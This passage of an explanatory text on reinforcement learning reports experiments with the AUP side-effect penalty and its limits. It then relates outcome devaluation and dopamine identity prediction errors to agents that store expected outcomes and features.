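The measure of side effects compares the green cells at the end of each episode with where they would have been if the agent had not interfered. The table compares AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy) | 28% | Higher |
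| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler method, which penalises any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

Turner and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a random weighting of the pixels. That version reduced side effects only slightly in the first three tasks. In the fourth, it cut them by 48% and earned as much reward as AUP, although one sentence of the paper describes its performance there as extremely poor. So the learned encoder seems to help in some tasks but not to be essential to the method.

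Letting the encoder output more numbers usually led to more side effects, probably because the agent found the resulting auxiliary rewards harder to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked poorly, although adding more had helped in the small grid worlds. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving. In these further tests, which used the easy building task, AUP's usual settings left just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 28%. The results also varied with the randomly generated levels.

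Surprisingly, one number works even though it is unlikely to encode whether each green pattern is intact. AUP compares how much of the auxiliary reward the agent could still collect, not the number itself before and after an action. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces that amount for many different rewards. If so, the encoder does not need to identify the green cells.

Nobody labelled the damage in this case, but the designer, rather than the learned feature, still determined what counted as damage by assuming that a large change in what the agent can achieve is bad. The penalty could miss harm that leaves those abilities unchanged, such as a scuffed wall. It can also discourage harmless changes, because it penalises increases in auxiliary value as well as decreases.

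AUP also has practical limits. It needs an action that amounts to doing nothing, and the agent can still cause damage while it learns. In the main experiments, Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same eight levels used for training. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO.

### When an outcome changes its worth

A tie can also break because an outcome becomes more or less valuable. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, and likes the pellets and sugar water equally. An experimenter then gives it pellets away from the lever and chain, followed by a drug that makes it ill. When the rat returns to the lever and chain, which no longer deliver anything, it typically presses the lever less than it pulls the chain. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

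A learner that stores only a scalar value for each action would not show this preference. Say both actions have a value of 1. The illness occurred away from the lever, so it does not update the lever's value. During the test, neither action brings a reward, so each press lowers the lever's value as much as each pull lowers the chain's. If the lever delivered pellets again, now worth 0, a learner with a step size of 0.1 would need seven presses to halve the lever's value. A learner that also stored which food each action produces could lower the worth of pellets once and recalculate the lever's value without pressing it.

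To keep that record up to date, the learner has to notice when an action starts to produce something different, even if the new outcome is worth the same. On the standard account, which *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* sets out, brief changes in the activity of dopamine neurons signal the difference between the received and the predicted reward. This is much like the error in temporal-difference learning. If an animal expects chocolate milk and gets vanilla milk that it likes equally, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. With a separate entry for each flavour, the error is

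(0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, +1)

The two entries add up to 0, but each shows what to correct.

In 2017, Takahashi and colleagues found that dopamine neurons respond to a change in a reward's identity even when its value stays the same. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* describes these responses in rats and humans. The paper suggests these responses may help the brain learn the features of a reward.

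A general signal of surprise would not be enough for this, since it would not show which feature had changed. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) report in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that groups of dopamine neurons carry information about what was unexpected. This makes it more plausible that dopamine neurons help animals learn features, but a response to a change does not prove that the animal learns from it.

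In another experiment, an animal first experiences stimulus A followed by stimulus B, with no reward, so both are worth nothing. Later, B appears without A and is followed by a reward. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that dopamine neurons then respond to A, although A was never paired with the reward. A learner that stored only values would still give A a value of 0, because B was worth nothing when it followed A. To predict a reward from A, the animal must have learned the link between A and B before either had any value.

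An artificial agent that stores expected outcomes can adjust to new rewards in a similar way, as in the key task when the treasure's reward rose. The learned features keep the outcomes separate, but they don't supply the new values. The rat gets these from the illness, and the artificial agent gets them from new rewards or weights. The stored outcomes are also those expected under the old policy. If the reward for each apple changed from 1 to −1, the record of five apples and one treasure would give taking the key a value of −5 + 1 = −4, even though an agent that could walk past the apples would get 1.

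New weights also cannot recover a distinction that the features have lost. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with a method that trains a network as usual, then retrains only its last layer on a few examples from the new setting. This resembles giving an agent new reward weights while keeping its old features. On the bird photos, retraining the last layer with 128 new labels worked less well than DivDis did with 4.

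The CoinRun helper that saw only the agent's features is a closer comparison, because it learned from rewards in the new levels. Those rewards depended on reaching the coin, but the helper learned to ask for help near ledges.
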